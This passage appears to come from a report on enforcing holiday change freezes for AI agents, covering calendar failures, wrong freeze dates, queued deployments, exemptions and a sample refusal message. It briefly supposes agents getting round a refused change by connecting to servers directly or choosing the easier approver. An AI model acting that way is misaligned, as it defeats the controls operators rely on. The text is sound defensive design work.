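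The British agency comes closest to recommending time rules. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the agency advises limiting what agents can do and "when", and revoking extra access once a task is complete. Much of this is still provisional. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency issued further advice in August but described it as interim. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows that NIST is still collecting comments for its project on agents' identity and permissions. NIST also acknowledges that just-in-time access is not yet common practice.

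### When the calendar is unavailable or wrong

If a check can't reach the freeze calendar, it has to either refuse the change or allow it. Refusing delays some work if no freeze is in effect, but allowing a change during a freeze breaks the freeze. The six agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, which favours refusal.

A working calendar can still fail to answer when too many agents query it at once. AWS accepts ten state queries a second, so if thirty agents queried it in the same second, about twenty would get no answer. One shared program could instead keep a recent copy of the state for all of them, either by querying the calendar every minute or by receiving a notification when the state changes, as AWS's *Getting the state of a change calendar* describes. The company might let agents rely on a copy up to fifteen minutes old. Once the copy is older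 than that, agents could still read logs but not make changes.

If the same outage takes down the calendar and the website, a check that refuses changes when it can't read the calendar would block the repair. A person on call therefore needs separate emergency credentials that work without the calendar, and the company needs to test them before the holidays.

A working calendar can also contain the wrong dates. GitLab's record of its 2025 Christmas lock, *2025-12-22* (2025), gives the end date as 5 January 2026 in the title but 5 December 2026 in the end-date field. A person would spot the mistake at once, but software that read the field would have kept the lock in force for another eleven months. A simple safeguard is to reject any freeze longer than three weeks unless a second person confirms it.

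The written policy can also differ from what the software enforces. In GitLab's *PCL Language regarding deploys is not clear*, an employee asked whether to change the dates on which the deployment tool blocked releases or the wording of the policy, because the two didn't seem to match. An agent with the policy in its system prompt could face the same conflict. Companies can avoid it by generating the agent's freeze notice and the software's dates from one record.

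### Work already running or queued

Argo CD's "sync overrun" setting lets an automatic sync finish if it began before a freeze, though new syncs still have to wait. Without the setting, the freeze blocks the running sync too. If several freezes apply at once, all of them must have the setting on for the sync to finish.

Checking for a freeze at every tool call is more likely to leave a job half done than checking once at the start, because each step is examined separately. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's orders to a new database table. It copies the existing orders, switches the website to the new table, then copies the orders that arrived in the meantime. If the freeze begins after the second step, the check blocks the third, and those later orders are missing from the website. A single check at the start would have either let the agent finish all three steps or prevented it from starting.

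A company could therefore have its software approve the whole job and start it only if there is plenty of time left:

time until the freeze ≥ estimated duration × safety margin

Multiplying the agent's estimate by four would cover the typical errors in the AgentTime forecasts. A job the agent expects to take half an hour would then have to start by 16:00 for a freeze at 18:00. If the job still overran, the agent would keep permission only to finish or undo it, and the software would alert the engineer on call. GitLab already asks staff to estimate carefully how long its riskiest changes will take and, ideally, to include points where they can safely stop.

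Queued releases can cause the opposite problem by going live during a freeze. In GitLab's *Dynamically apply deploy freezes to existing pipelines*, a user described a team that tests each release for a long time before an engineer deploys it to the live site by hand. If the pipeline already existed when the freeze began, the engineer could still deploy the release, apparently because GitLab had applied the freeze rules only when it created the pipeline. An agent with permission to start that last step could do the same. The freeze check therefore has to run when the deployment starts. In GitLab's current sample job, the first command stops the job if a freeze is in force.

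### Exemptions at three in the morning

During a hard lock, GitLab lets staff make changes to resolve a serious incident if the on-call engineer and the on-call incident manager both approve. The incident manager then informs senior staff. Both approvers are already on duty, so this can work at night. *Change Management* requires a vice-president's approval for other exceptions, but the Runway page requires a senior director's. An engineer who needs an exception on 27 December loses time working out which one to call, and an agent might pick whichever approver is easier to reach.

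A freeze can also protect a repair. If an engineer restores an old version of a service by hand, the next automatic release may put the faulty version back. GitLab uses its deploy freeze to pause releases of that one service until someone has fixed the fault. A freeze would be just as useful against an agent that sees the old version and tries to update it.

Security fixes need their own exemption because the live site may be working normally when one arrives. This exemption is easy to leave out of the software. Agent Zone, an anonymous reference site, has a sample freeze policy that exempts critical and high-severity security patches, but its sample code allows only approved emergency changes, so it would block a patch filed as routine during a freeze. GitLab asks its security team whether any urgent patches are about to arrive before it declares a lock at short notice.

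GitLab has also made planned exceptions to keep its backlog down. GitLab's *2023-04-05* (2023) lists four deployments and one set of database changes during a hard lock from 5 to 10 April. The company normally received 100 to 200 changes a day and deployed about five times, so each deployment contained 20 to 40 changes. At that rate, a single deployment after six days would have contained 600 to 1,200. Four deployments reduced this to 150 to 300 each, though the actual numbers were probably lower because the lock ran over Easter. The plan required the engineer on call to approve each deployment, and staff had to enter a written reason to override the block for at least one of them.

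These exceptions were few, and people planned them. Agents could request exceptions far more often. If thirty agents each asked for two during an eight-hour night, the engineer on call would get a request every eight minutes on average. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" by reflex. A company could limit requests to open incidents and urgent security patches, and have the software hold everything else, without alerting anyone, until the freeze ends.

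Overrides can be too difficult to use, however. GitLab's *Allow overrides for Deploy Freezes*, an early proposal for the product, argues that more teams would adopt freezes if they knew they could override them. It suggests giving that power to the people who can set a freeze. At night those people may be asleep, so the engineer on call needs it too. The company should count the overrides afterwards. If people overrode most of the refusals for one service, the freeze probably shouldn't cover that service.

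### A refusal the agent can use

An agent needs to know that a refusal is deliberate. GitLab's *Set a deploy freeze from the API* describes a first version of the deploy freeze in which a blocked job didn't appear and produced no error or message. The current sample job prints "INFRASTRUCTURE OUTAGE WINDOW". That could be worse than no message, because an agent whose work includes repairs might start looking for the outage.

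The invented company's software could return this message instead:

> This change was refused because the holiday freeze covers the orders database until 2027-01-04T09:00+00:00. This is not a fault. Do not retry or use another route. Save the change on its ticket. You may read logs, investigate old faults and test waiting changes. If this change would repair an open incident, contact the engineer on call.

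The software can fill in the message's end time from the calendar, so the date stays correct if the freeze is extended. The message also puts the rule back into the agent's context when the agent needs it, much as a pinned instruction does.

But the message is only text, and an agent might respond to a refusal from the pipeline by connecting to the server directly. The six agencies recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, a company could make an agent's access read-only after its second attempt at the same forbidden change and have an engineer read the log in the morning.
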